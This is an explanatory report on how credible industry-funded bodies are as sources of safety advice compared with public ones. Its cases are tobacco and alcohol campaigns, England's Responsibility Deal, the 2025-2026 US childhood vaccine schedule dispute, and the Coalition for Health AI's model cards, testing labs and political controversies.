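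Tobacco company advertisements aimed at young people made little difference to any of these outcomes. The companies also ran advertisements urging parents to talk to their children about smoking. Among students in the 10th and 12th grades, mostly aged 15 to 18, each additional viewing of these parent-focused advertisements was associated with 12% higher odds of intending to smoke and 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month. If 20% of a group smoked, a 12% increase in the odds would raise the share to about 22%.

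Wakefield and colleagues found a correlation for only one type of advertisement, and only among older students. Their results support the claim that company advertising aimed at teenagers was useless, but give less support to Healton's claim that it did harm.

Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, followed the same students from 2000 to 2002 and reached a similar conclusion. Students who recalled more of "Think. Don't Smoke" were more likely to say they would smoke soon, but they were not significantly more likely to start. Only 47% of the original 34,740 students completed all three surveys, and smokers were among those most likely to drop out. The researchers gave extra weight to students who resembled the dropouts, which only partly corrects for the losses.

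One explanation for the poor results is that the company and health officials had different goals. Carolyn Levy, who directed Philip Morris's youth programmes, admitted under questioning at a trial that the programmes aimed to delay smoking until the age of 18, according to Wakefield and colleagues in HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*. Public campaigns aim to stop people from ever starting. An advertisement that treats smoking as a decision for adults may attract a 16-year-old who wants to seem grown up. Slater discusses this "forbidden fruit" effect as a possible reason for the results, but none of these studies tested it.

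More recently, researchers showed tobacco control advertisements to Chinese adolescents, who ranked the one from Philip Morris among the least effective. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents* reports that they disliked its romance and humour. This is evidence only about persuasion, and an American advertisement from around 2000 may simply have looked old and foreign to them.

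The evidence that "truth" reduced smoking is stronger, though not as strong as its supporters suggest. A later study by Farrelly's team used surveys of about 50,000 students to compare media markets that received more of the campaign with those that received less. Smoking fell from 25.8% to 18% between 2000 and 2002, and the team attributed about a fifth of that fall (1.64 of 7.8 percentage points) to "truth". CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, gives the yearly decline as 3.2% before the campaign and 6.8% after it began.

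Slater thinks these evaluators' closeness to the campaign may be a concern. He gives more weight to a study of anti-tobacco advertising by state governments. That study, which also accounted for other tobacco policies, found that teenagers in markets with more of the advertising had 26% lower odds of smoking.

A randomised experiment would give stronger evidence, and Davis and colleagues tried one. They randomly chose some of a set of matched communities to receive extra "truth" advertising, which raised exposure there to at least the national average. Smoking and attitudes afterwards did not differ significantly between these communities and the others. But teenagers in the communities with extra advertising were only slightly more aware of the campaign, so the experiment was a weak test of its effect.

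Public campaigns can also fail, or lose their independence. Slater describes a Californian experiment in which advertisements attacking the tobacco industry had no significant effect on students' intention to smoke, while true stories about victims reduced it by 35%. Florida's original "truth" campaign began by attacking the industry but had to change its message, and political pressure kept such advertisements out of several other campaigns. A public health agency that depends on politicians for its budget may therefore have to leave out some of what it knows.

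### Testing alcohol advertisements by experiment

Alcohol companies often jointly fund organisations that run responsible-drinking campaigns, such as DrinkWise in Australia. In late 2015, researchers in Australia randomly assigned 2,923 adults who drank every week to watch three advertisements from either industry-funded organisations or governments and health charities. The 749 people in the industry group saw advertisements drawn at random from a set of 28, while the 2,174 in the public health group saw advertisements drawn from a set of 83.

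Because participants were randomly assigned to advertisements, differences in memory or prior attitudes are unlikely to explain the results. Viewers of the industry advertisements had 23% lower odds of intending to avoid alcohol completely in the next week and 18% lower odds of intending to drink less on each occasion, a difference of about five percentage points in each case. These viewers also felt slightly less motivated to cut down and were slightly more likely to think of drinkers as fun.

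The industry and public advertisements did not differ significantly on the other four of the eight measures, which included motivation to behave responsibly or avoid getting drunk, and motivation to keep alcohol away from minors. An industry-funded organisation could fairly answer that these were its aims and that its advertisements did about as well on them, on average, as the public ones, but the ranking of individual advertisements weakens this defence. If the two groups had been equally good, about 25% of the industry advertisements would have fallen in the bottom quarter of all 111, but 33% did for responsible behaviour and 40% for protecting minors.

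The experiment did not measure how much anyone drank afterwards. It also had no group that saw neither kind of advertisement, so it cannot show whether the industry's advertisements made people keener to drink or only less keen to stop. The researchers had expected glamorous images of drinkers to explain the industry advertisements' weaker results, but viewers who found drinkers more fun were no less motivated to cut down, so something else in the advertisements must be responsible.

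Five of the researchers worked for a non-profit that campaigns to reduce harm from alcohol, so they too had an interest in the results. Random assignment and the use of every eligible advertisement they could find left them little room to bias the comparison, although they chose the questions.

### How a health message can mislead

A website can mislead readers by naming some of the cancers that alcohol causes and leaving out the most common ones. In 2018 Mark Petticrew and colleagues examined what 27 industry-funded organisations around the world told the public about alcohol and cancer. *Reply to Comment on Maani Hessari*, written later by some of the same researchers, reports that some organisations denied or left out the link, misstated the size of the risk, or turned the discussion to other causes. *Bibliometric Analysis of Corporate Social Responsibility and Its Impact on Community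 Health* notes that the organisations tended to play down breast and colorectal cancer while drawing attention to rarer types.

Drinkaware, a British charity that calls itself independent but was on the researchers' list of industry-funded bodies, disputed this study of accuracy. In the charity's published reply, *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware's website*, Larsen, Wallace and colleagues (2018) argued that the researchers had disregarded other information on the site and misrepresented the order and prominence of its cancer information. The researchers answered with further examples from Drinkaware that they considered misleading.

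A similar argument followed a study of heart disease. The head of Educ'alcool, a Canadian organisation, said that its information was unbiased and similar to what bodies without industry funding published. He offered a table of risks as evidence. Petticrew, van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2022) replied in *Educ’ Alcool’s misinformation* that the table was in a PDF report, where ordinary website visitors would not easily find it.

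Both disputes are about what counts as the message. Petticrew and colleagues have a good point about prominence, because a warning does little for a reader who never reaches it. But as Drinkaware complains, judging a site by selected pages could make a careful organisation look dishonest. A better test would be to have ordinary readers use each site and then ask them what they believe about cancer.

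In 2006 a US federal judge ruled against the cigarette companies on the accuracy of their claims and ordered them to publish corrections on matters such as addiction, second-hand smoke and the supposed benefits of "light" cigarettes. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* dates the first television and newspaper corrections to November 2017. The companies' appeals and other litigation had delayed them for eleven years, so a public authority could compel an accurate message that the companies had not given voluntarily, but could not do so quickly.

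"Drink responsibly" is vague because it gives no amount. Someone who drinks eight beers and takes a taxi home may feel he has followed the advice. The official Australian guidelines at the time of the experiment advised no more than two standard drinks a day on average and no more than four on any occasion, so the same man could tell he had exceeded them.

When researchers asked people what industry slogans meant, several slogans drew four or more interpretations, including knowing one's limits and looking cool while drinking. Young adults had the same difficulty with "How to Drink Properly", a 2014 DrinkWise campaign with a James Bond-like presenter. Many thought it encouraged drinking and noticed that it never defined responsible drinking.

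Industry messages can present harm as the fault of a few people who misuse an otherwise safe product. *Labelling the debate*, a recent analysis of what the alcohol industry told the EU about Ireland's plan for health warnings on bottles, found that companies blamed "excessive" or "abusive" consumption by a small number of problem drinkers. Heavy drinkers do run the highest risks, but the World Health Organization objects to terms such as "harmful use" and "responsible drinking" in discussions of cancer because they imply that some other level of drinking carries no risk. These terms also direct attention to the drinker's self-control and away from the price, strength and marketing of the drink, which the companies control.

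Industry groups argue openly against cancer labels. *News Media and the Influence of the Alcohol Industry* counted their arguments in news coverage of a labelling trial in Yukon, Canada, and of the Irish proposal. The most common argument was that a cancer warning would be inaccurate, unproven or incomplete, with 18 mentions in Canada and 25 in Ireland. They also argued that the link was too complex for a label and that labels should mention alcohol's health benefits too. Companies told the EU that they preferred digital labels, which customers read by scanning a code with a phone. Most customers don't scan the codes, according to research that *Labelling the debate* cites, so a company can publish an accurate warning that few people see.

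### The Public Health Responsibility Deal

England tried to combine the industry's reach with the government's mandate. From 2011 to 2015 the Department of Health ran the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies and other organisations made voluntary pledges on alcohol, food, physical activity and health at work. Andrew Lansley, then health secretary, said partnership would secure "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* also quotes him as saying companies could reach people in ways that others could not.

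Six health bodies, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, joined the early discussions on alcohol but then refused to sign. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* reports that they objected to the industry's conflict of interest and to weak policies that suited it, and that they could not see what would happen to a company that failed to keep its commitments.

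Some of the alcohol pledges were precise enough to check. Companies promised that by December 2013 more than 80% of products on the shelf would show the alcohol content in units, the official drinking guidelines and a warning about pregnancy. Another pledge, to provide "simple and consistent information" in pubs and clubs, was vaguer, and a landlord could meet it by putting up a poster.

The evaluators, at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, asked whether the Deal had caused companies to do anything new. *Getting England to be more physically active* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) describes their method for the exercise measures. They first reviewed the evidence on whether the promised measures worked, then read each organisation's published plans and progress reports and judged how likely it was that the organisation would have acted without the Deal.

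In 2015, the same team applied this method to alcohol and judged that about 65% of the organisations had pledged actions to which they already appeared committed. The government could announce a pledge from every signatory, although on this estimate at most about 35% had promised anything new. This is the same selection effect, and before-and-after figures would not reveal it, because a company that was already changing its labels would have improved during the Deal anyway.

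The 65% is a judgement based on documents that the companies wrote themselves. Some companies might have presented old plans as new ones to please the minister, which would make the true share higher. Making a public promise might also have stopped some companies from dropping existing plans, a benefit that the method would miss. Even so, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) took the Deal's lack of impact in all four areas as their starting point and tried to explain it in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*.

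Even when a pledge has precise targets, companies can get credit for what they have already done. In 2010, a group of 16 leading American food manufacturers pledged to sell a trillion fewer calories by 2012 and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, a systematic review, reports that the companies measured both targets from 2007. The group formed only in October 2009, so any fall in calories sold during the two previous years counted towards the pledge.

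## Vaccine advice from US health authorities and medical societies, 2025 to 2026

Public campaigns mostly did better than company ones in the tobacco and alcohol studies, but an American dispute over childhood vaccines gives reason to doubt that a public authority is always the more credible source of safety advice. Between May 2025 and January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which issues national vaccine advice, cut the number of diseases against which it recommended vaccinating all children from 17 to 11. The American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional society of children's doctors, rejected the cuts and published its own schedule. By late January more than half the states had stopped relying on the CDC for at least some childhood vaccines, and in March a federal judge suspended the changes.

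### How the United States normally makes vaccine recommendations

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a vaccine. The CDC then advises who should get it and at what age. Since 1964, vaccine policy has first gone through the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, as Christensen, Howard and McPhillips (2026) explain in *US judge blocks Kennedy's efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*. Its members review research on safety and effectiveness, discuss it in public and vote on a recommendation. The CDC's director considers the vote and makes the final decision.

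ACIP's votes have legal consequences, although government lawyers have called the committee "purely advisory". Most private health plans must cover the vaccines it recommends without charging the patient. Laws on Medicaid, veterans' benefits and the federal Vaccines for Children programme also refer to its recommendations, according to *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, a Your Local Epidemiologist newsletter article that sides with the Academy.

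Private insurers get time to adjust before they must cover a newly recommended vaccine. International Business Times UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) gives the example of a health plan that runs by calendar year. If ACIP recommended a vaccine in December 2026, the plan might have to cover it from January 2028. If the panel voted a month later, the date could slip to January 2029. The deadline for COVID-19 vaccines is 15 days.

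States decide which vaccines children need to attend school, and in the past they typically based their own recommendations on those of the CDC and ACIP. Some states allow pharmacists to give only the vaccines that ACIP recommends.

### How the federal schedule changed

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for years, became health secretary in 2025. In May he ended the routine recommendation of COVID-19 vaccines for children. In June he dismissed all 17 members of ACIP and replaced them within about two days. He called the old panel a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", although its members had disclosed their interests in detail. The Academy and other medical groups sued.

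In December the new panel voted to stop recommending that every baby be vaccinated against hepatitis B at birth. The CDC agreed that the birth dose should no longer be routine for babies whose mothers had tested negative for the virus.

The largest change bypassed the panel. On 5 December President Trump told health officials to compare the American schedule with those of other rich countries and to update it if they found better practices abroad. Two federal officials finished the comparison on 2 January. Three days later the acting CDC director, Jim O'Neill, signed a memorandum adopting their recommendations (ContagionLive, 2026). Vaccines against rotavirus, influenza, hepatitis A and one group of meningococcal infections came off the routine list. Doctors could still give them to children at high risk, or to others after discussing the decision with parents.

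Kates and Bell (2026) report in *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* that the number of diseases covered by routine federal childhood vaccine recommendations has fallen from 17 to 11 since May. Federal officials often give the earlier total as 18 because they include an antibody injection against RSV, a respiratory virus. On 26 January the Academy released a schedule that kept the routine recommendations, according to *Pediatric group breaks with CDC's revised vaccine schedule* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

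### The federal officials' case

Tracy Beth Høeg, acting head of the FDA's drug centre, and Martin Kulldorff, a chief science officer at the health department, made the comparison. In their *Assessment of the U.S. Childhood and Adolescent Immunization Schedule* (2026), they call the United States an outlier among its peers. They found that other rich countries agreed on vaccinating against ten diseases, including measles, polio and whooping cough. They added chickenpox and proposed vaccinating all children against these 11.

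Whether the United States is an outlier depends partly on how one counts. Høeg and Kulldorff count at least 84 vaccine doses in 57 shots, because they count a combined shot as several doses. CIDRAP's *The myth of an over-vaccinated America* instead counts the diseases that each country vaccinates against by early childhood. Most high-income countries cover about 12 to 15, and on this measure the United States is in the same range as Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Denmark, which the federal officials repeatedly cite as a model, covers the fewest diseases.

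Høeg and Kulldorff also argue that a shorter schedule would protect uptake of the most important vaccines. Trust in health care fell from 71.5% to 40.1% between 2020 and 2024, they write, and vaccination against measles, mumps and rubella fell from 95.2% to 92.7%. They blame pandemic policies such as school closures and COVID-19 vaccine mandates. They also cite Danish health officials, who decided against recommending hepatitis B vaccine for every child partly because some parents might think it unimportant and become less willing to accept other vaccines.

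This argument is serious because a recommendation doesn't protect children whose parents ignore it. But Høeg and Kulldorff also report that childhood vaccination rates were high and stable in the decade before the pandemic, when the schedule was already much longer than in 1980. That suggests the schedule's length was not the main cause of the later fall, so shortening it might not reverse that fall.

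The officials also want to give parents more choice. They point out that most of the peer countries reach high vaccination rates without mandates, and propose that insurers continue to cover every vaccine on the 2025 schedule. They say that no major institution has fully evaluated the schedule as a whole, and call for randomised trials, such as trials of vaccination at different ages. Missing research is a good reason to run trials, but it is not a basis for choosing which vaccines to stop recommending in the meantime.

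The Academy's president, Andrew Racine, objected that Denmark's population, health system and disease risks differ greatly from America's, as Salon (2026) reports. Hepatitis B vaccination illustrates his point, because exempting the babies of mothers who test negative is safe only if hospitals reliably test the mothers. In a study of American medical records, one pregnant woman in ten had no test, according to The Insider's *В США доля привитых от гепатита B младенцев упала до 66%* (2026), a Russian-language news report.

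### The court ruling and the stalled panel

On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended the January schedule, 13 of the new panel's 15 appointments and every vote the panel had taken. His order was a preliminary injunction, which applies while the lawsuit continues. Murphy ruled on how officials had made their decisions, not on which vaccines children need. He objected that the CDC had bypassed ACIP and given no adequate reason for abandoning its usual procedure. He also found that the new panel broke a law requiring federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced.

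Murphy wrote that at most six of the members seemed to have meaningful expertise in vaccines. Retsef Levi, a suspended member, questioned whether a judge was qualified to assess this, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, an article by tdefender in the newsletter of a group that opposes the Academy in court. However, a judge doesn't need to be a vaccine expert to compare people's careers with the qualifications that a committee's rules require.

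The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. At a hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed or justified this remedy (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). Only two members escaped the broad suspension, so it must have covered at least four of the six whose expertise Murphy recognised.

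The panel has not met since December 2025. According to *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP* (Demasi, 2026), the health department asked for nominations on 30 October 2026, with applications due by the end of the year, but did not say whether it would replace all existing members.

With the panel suspended, the president issued vaccine advice himself. In May, in the White House's *Realigning United States Core Childhood Vaccine Recommendations with Best Practices*, he had ordered the CDC and ACIP to review Høeg and Kulldorff's assessment. In August he signed an order recommending vaccination against the 11 diseases on their list. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), the order also recommends splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three shots and giving every vaccine at a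 separate visit. A child who now gets two combined shots would need six visits for the same protection.

The assessment gives little support for this. Høeg and Kulldorff mention some parents' worries about several vaccines on one day but did not evaluate vaccine timing. They also praise Denmark for using a five-in-one vaccine to reduce the number given together. In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), KFF judged the order unlikely to have an immediate or sweeping effect, because courts had blocked similar changes and more states were setting their own policies.

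### Who follows which schedule?

KFF, a non-profit health research organisation, has counted the states, including Washington, DC, that use a source other than the CDC and ACIP for childhood vaccine recommendations. Most of those that had made this change by January 2026 said they would follow the Academy. The latest figures are from KFF's *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026).

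| Date | States using another source | For all childhood vaccines | For some vaccines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | 22 | 9 | 13 |
| 20 January 2026 | 28 | 25 | 3 |
| 4 May 2026 | 30 | 27 | 3 |

These 30 decisions largely followed party lines and were not independent judgements of the medical evidence. By May, all 25 places that KFF lists as Democratic had stopped following CDC recommendations for at least some vaccines, compared with five of the 26 states with Republican governors. Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge's *29 States and D.C. Now Reject Federal Vaccine Guidance* reports that Virginia announced its switch in February, soon after a Democratic governor replaced a Republican. The change of governor is a more likely explanation than new evidence about vaccines. The Republican exceptions are more informative because party loyalty cannot explain them. Alaska and Mississippi,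 for example, kept recommending hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns.

The May figures are also less informative than the January ones about what states tell parents. By then, Murphy's ruling had restored the earlier federal recommendations, which are close to the Academy's, so a state could get similar advice from either source.

Insurers mostly continued to pay for vaccines. AHIP, their trade association, announced that its members would keep covering the existing vaccines at no charge through 2026, according to KFF's *Tracking State Actions on Vaccine Policy and Access*. AHIP later extended the pledge to the end of 2027. The pledge gave patients some security, but it committed insurers only to continuing what they were already doing.

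The pledge is also limited to vaccines that ACIP has recommended. In August 2026 the FDA approved a new Moderna flu vaccine for adults aged 50 and over, but ACIP was suspended and could not recommend it. One 63-year-old man with asthma had to pay $40 for the shot. Medical societies wrote their own advice on autumn vaccines, but that advice does not oblige insurers to pay.

States can fill only part of this gap. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that eight states required some insurers to cover more than the federal minimum as of December 2025. Those laws do not apply to plans in which employers insure their own staff, and such plans cover about two-thirds of people with insurance through work.

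Doctors who followed the Academy also faced a possible legal risk. Kennedy had warned that anyone whose recommendations differed from the CDC's would lose the protection from lawsuits that a 1986 vaccine injury law provides, according to Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026).

The study that The Insider describes found that the share of infants vaccinated against hepatitis B fell from 80% in 2022 to about 66% in 2026. The decline began in 2023, before Kennedy took office, and then accelerated. Vaccination also fell among babies of infected mothers, from about 98% in 2020 to 94% in early 2026, although the new federal advice did not exempt them from vaccination. Vaccination records do not show whose advice doctors and parents followed, but the researchers suggest distrust of vaccines and confusion over the changing recommendations as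 likely reasons for the decline.

### Trust and conflicts of interest

In a March 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 77% of Americans said they trusted the Academy, Reason reports. Only about four in ten were confident that Kennedy was providing trustworthy health information. These figures compare a medical society with a politician, so they do not show how much people trust the CDC's scientists. The 77% average may also hide a large difference between the parties. For example, 95% trust in one party and 59% in another of equal size would give the same average. Kates and Bell describe a growing partisan divide in public opinion on vaccines.

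Trust is also different from independence. Kennedy justified dismissing the old panel by citing its members' financial ties to drug companies. Such ties are a legitimate concern even when disclosed. But the new members owed their seats to Kennedy, whose views on vaccines were well known, and many of them had expressed anti-vaccine views themselves. Høeg and Kulldorff also worked for his department, so they had a reason to reach conclusions he would welcome.

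Children's doctors have financial interests too. Høeg and Kulldorff point out that insurers pay some doctors bonuses for high vaccination rates among their patients. If vaccine makers give the Academy money, that is another conflict of interest.

The comparison with other countries partly tests whether such interests lengthened the schedule. British and German health authorities gain nothing from American doctors' bonuses, yet by CIDRAP's count their countries vaccinate young children against a similar number of diseases. This supports the general length of the Academy's list, but not necessarily every vaccine on it.

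### What carries over to industry bodies

The Academy's reputation is poor evidence that an industry body deserves the same trust. The Academy's members may earn money from giving vaccines, but they don't make the vaccines, and they treat the children who fall ill. Members of an AI industry body sell the products its norms cover, as the sponsors of the tobacco and alcohol campaigns did.

An industry body could more easily adopt ACIP's normal procedure by holding its meetings in public, choosing members for relevant expertise, publishing their interests and explaining each decision. But it would usually be free to stop doing so. The Academy could sue the government because federal law requires advisory committees to be balanced. A critic who thinks an industry body has filled a committee with sympathetic experts will often have no such law to rely on.

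States could quickly stop following the CDC's vaccine schedule because the Academy already had the expertise to write its own. If a government gave poor advice on AI safety for political reasons, the public would need a similar alternative, with experts and data that did not come mainly from the developers. Such an alternative could not fully replace a public authority, just as the Academy could recommend a new vaccine to parents but could not require insurers to cover it.

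## The Coalition for Health AI

American hospitals use AI to warn of sepsis, summarise patients' notes and process insurance requests. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit, writes guidance on choosing and running these tools. Federal agencies and the World Health Organization (WHO) have issued norms for many of the same products, so CHAI's guidance can be compared directly with theirs.

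CHAI's standing in Washington has changed quickly. Two senior health officials sat on its board under President Biden. Under President Trump, the deputy health secretary called it a potential "cartel", and a year later the health department repealed a rule that closely resembled CHAI's best-known product.

### Members, money and control

Brian Anderson, a former family doctor, helped found CHAI in 2021 and is now its chief executive. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* lists CHAI's founding partners as including hospitals such as Mass General Brigham, the health companies CVS and UnitedHealth, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google. CHAI usually counts more than 3,000 member organisations, but slides by its policy director, Orr-Ewing (2025), give a figure of 5,000 and report that 75% of members describe themselves as "industry".

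CHAI is therefore an industry body, but an unusual one, because its members include both hospitals that buy AI and companies that sell it. Anderson points out that the doctor and the hospital are liable if a tool harms someone, so hospitals have a strong reason to demand information that vendors might prefer to withhold. Some hospitals also develop AI themselves; Mayo Clinic, another founder, tests its own algorithms as well as commercial ones.

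Founding health systems, including Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million to CHAI, according to Fierce Healthcare's early 2026 investigation, *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. One startup told the reporter that some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. Revenue sharing gives an organisation a reason to speak well of a company's products, and CHAI recommends selected companies to its members.

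In 2025, researchers from companies such as Amazon, Intel, Oracle and Microsoft led CHAI's roughly 15 working groups. Each company gets one seat in a group. Anderson says that CHAI's 700 startup members outnumber the large technology companies. But the founding partners, unlike ordinary startups, had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reports to the board of directors.

Hospitals have more control in at least one newer group. In August the Coalition for Health AI (2026) announced a cybersecurity group with a 14-member leadership council. Eight of the 14 work for hospitals or clinics and three for technology companies.

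Membership is weak evidence of how a company behaves, because anyone can join. Brado AI, which sells software for communicating with patients, joined in July and announced that its membership "reflects" its commitment to clinically governed AI (Brado AI, 2026). It had publicly adopted CHAI's aims, but the announcement included no evidence that the company complied with any particular norm.

### The model card

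A model card is a short, standard summary of an AI tool, which people often compare to the nutrition label on food. CHAI's version has fields for the tool's intended uses, its known risks and biases, the data used to develop it and its test results. A hospital considering a sepsis alarm could use the card to see whether the developer had tested the alarm on patients similar to the hospital's own.

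Vendors and hospitals negotiated in working groups over the minimum a card should disclose, and settled on general descriptions of the training data and methods. According to Anderson, companies do not have to reveal their intellectual property on the card. This makes it easier for them to take part, but it lets the vendor judge how much it can safely disclose. A rural clinic could learn little about whether a tool suits its patients from an accurate description such as "records from several large American hospitals".

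CHAI plans to publish completed cards in a national registry. When it previewed the registry in June 2025, it named 36 health systems and AI companies that were adopting the cards, according to Orr-Ewing. That is about 1% of a membership of 3,000. Some software can produce the cards automatically. For example, Signal1, which helps hospitals track their AI tools, offers the CHAI card as one of its reports.

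These are all signs of adoption, but they don't show how many products have a card, whether the cards are accurate, or whether any hospital has turned down a product because of one. CHAI's advantage over the early Responsible Care programme is that the people who read the cards are customers with money and patients at stake. They can refuse to buy if they spot a missing test result, although a false result is much harder to spot.

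### Why CHAI dropped its testing laboratories

In the medical journal JAMA in late 2023, CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs", independent laboratories that would test AI tools before hospitals bought them. Anderson spoke of about 30 laboratories, spread across the country to reflect its different populations, and said at least 32 companies were interested in providing the technology. The plan would have given health AI the third-party audits that most voluntary codes lack. However, a laboratory at a hospital like Mayo Clinic might have had to judge products that competed with the hospital's own.

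In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss the plan. They were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay for the tests and how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. Anderson was telling reporters at the time that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year. He later told Fierce Healthcare that the plan had collapsed near the start of Trump's second term. CHAI did not announce a change of direction until June 2025, when Anderson told members that "the assurance labs are not dead".

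Anderson now calls the laboratories a mistake and says CHAI misjudged what doctors and nurses wanted, which was help monitoring the tools they already used. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. If it spent $3 million on six models, or $500,000 each, overseeing 100 models at the same rate would cost $50 million a year. Signal1's chief operating officer, Mara Lederman, describes hospitals moving from 50 tools to 100 and then 300.

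This explains why CHAI took up monitoring, but it is a weaker reason to give up testing. One good test before a product goes on sale could save hundreds of hospitals from repeating the same work. The hospitals would still need to monitor the product, because it might perform worse on their own patients or deteriorate over time.

The unsettled question of who would pay for testing probably mattered more. Hospitals can free ride on a published test that others have paid for. If developers pay, the laboratory depends on the companies it judges. A government can solve this problem by funding the tests or requiring them. Days before Trump took office, the Biden health department wrote in its AI plan, citing the JAMA article, that it might make rules to encourage public-private testing. The change of president removed that prospect. Anderson describes a series of moments and does not single out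 the election, so this explanation rests mainly on timing.

CHAI had changed course months before the "cartel" accusation of October 2025, so the accusation did not cause the collapse. Earlier criticism from Republicans may have contributed.

CHAI recommended companies it called assurance resource providers in place of the laboratories. Most of them sell software for managing AI inside a hospital. BeeKeeperAI came closest to the original plan, because it tests heart-failure algorithms from different vendors on anonymised patient data from two medical schools. Hospitals can ask a developer to submit an algorithm to such a test before they buy it, but the developer can decline.

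CHAI's changing labels made it hard to know what its approval meant. In October 2025, Becker's Hospital Review reported that CHAI had certified two assurance labs (*Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*), although CHAI had by then abandoned its assurance lab network. Signal1 signed a certification agreement the same month. According to a Signal1 representative, CHAI told the companies four months later to stop describing themselves as certified.

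Fierce Healthcare's account relies partly on an anonymous executive who worked closely with CHAI, and the reporter accepted a job at a healthcare AI company while working on the story. But Anderson confirmed the main facts. Testing may still work on a smaller scale. The American Heart Association and the company Dandelion Health are developing a laboratory to test AI tools used for heart disease and related conditions.

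### Guidance with the Joint Commission

The Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits American hospitals, published guidance with CHAI in September 2025 on the responsible use of AI. The guidance is for organisations that use AI tools, not for developers. It covers governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety incidents, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. To follow it, a hospital with a sepsis alarm would need to put someone in charge of the alarm, keep checking its accuracy and teach nurses when to doubt it.

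In May 2026 the Coalition for Health AI (2026) released playbooks with more detailed instructions in eight areas, such as risk assessment and dealing with outside suppliers. More than 150 people helped write them. Hospitals can also use the playbooks to prepare for a voluntary certification that the Joint Commission was still developing. No hospital could yet have earned the certificate, so the public evidence consisted mainly of endorsements, such as praise from an AI manager at Mercy Health in the coalition's own press release.

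The Joint Commission gives this guidance more weight than CHAI could give it alone. Many hospitals rely on accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's conditions, so they could hardly ignore AI requirements that the Commission made part of accreditation. A voluntary certificate puts much less pressure on them. As with Responsible Care's certificates, a hospital could also earn one for good procedures despite bad results, for example if it had an excellent AI policy but an inaccurate sepsis alarm. The certificate would mean more if hospitals had to report how often their tools were wrong.

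CHAI has also advised public bodies, sometimes before the federal government did. On 11 May 2026 the Coalition for Health AI (2026) published guides for states that use AI to decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The federal health department had until 1 June to issue guidance on the new eligibility requirements. CHAI's guides would prohibit fully automated denials and require a person to review any decision against an applicant.

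Centene, a large Medicaid insurer, was one of the groups that led this work. States pay such insurers for each person they cover, so Centene had a financial reason to want people to stay enrolled. Its interest matched the applicants' here, but it might not match patients' interests in guidance on which treatments an insurer should approve.

### From the "smell test" to the "cartel"

Republicans in Congress first accused CHAI of regulatory capture in 2024. At a House hearing that May, Mariannette Miller-Meeks asked whether the FDA, which regulates medical devices and vaccines, would outsource certification to CHAI. She noted that Google and Microsoft were founding members and that Mayo Clinic, which employed some of CHAI's leaders, was using more than 200 AI tools. "It does not pass the smell test," she said. Jeff Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, replied that the agency might consider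 CHAI's work if it was useful, but that neither organisation worked for the other.

In June, Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA that small businesses had no assured place in CHAI's governance. The next month, the two federal officials on CHAI's board resigned their nonvoting seats. Micky Tripathi led federal health IT policy, and Troy Tazbaz directed the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence. Gizmodo reports that they cited conflicts of interest. Tripathi told Fierce Healthcare that he left after becoming the health department's chief AI officer, and the FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level.

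Miller-Meeks and three colleagues wrote to Tripathi late in 2024. Fox quotes their concern about "fee-based assurance labs which would be comprised of companies that compete" in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. They feared that large technology companies would gain an unfair advantage. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in health startups, made the same argument. The firm had an interest of its own, since startups would have had to pay for the tests or lose sales to companies that did.

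The Trump administration made the same accusation in October 2025. Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, told Politico that CHAI could become a "cartel" that pressed startups to join. He said nobody should feel compelled to "submit their work for the analysis of their competitors". O'Neill, who later signed the shortened vaccine schedule as acting head of the CDC, also wrote a Washington Examiner opinion article with Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner. In *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, they claimed that the Biden administration had given CHAI and its backers "the power to regulate and stifle health-tech startups".

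CHAI never had regulatory authority, as O'Neill himself stressed to Politico. Anderson replied that CHAI's work was voluntary and that it informed governments without making policy. He said startups joined to learn what hospitals wanted to buy.

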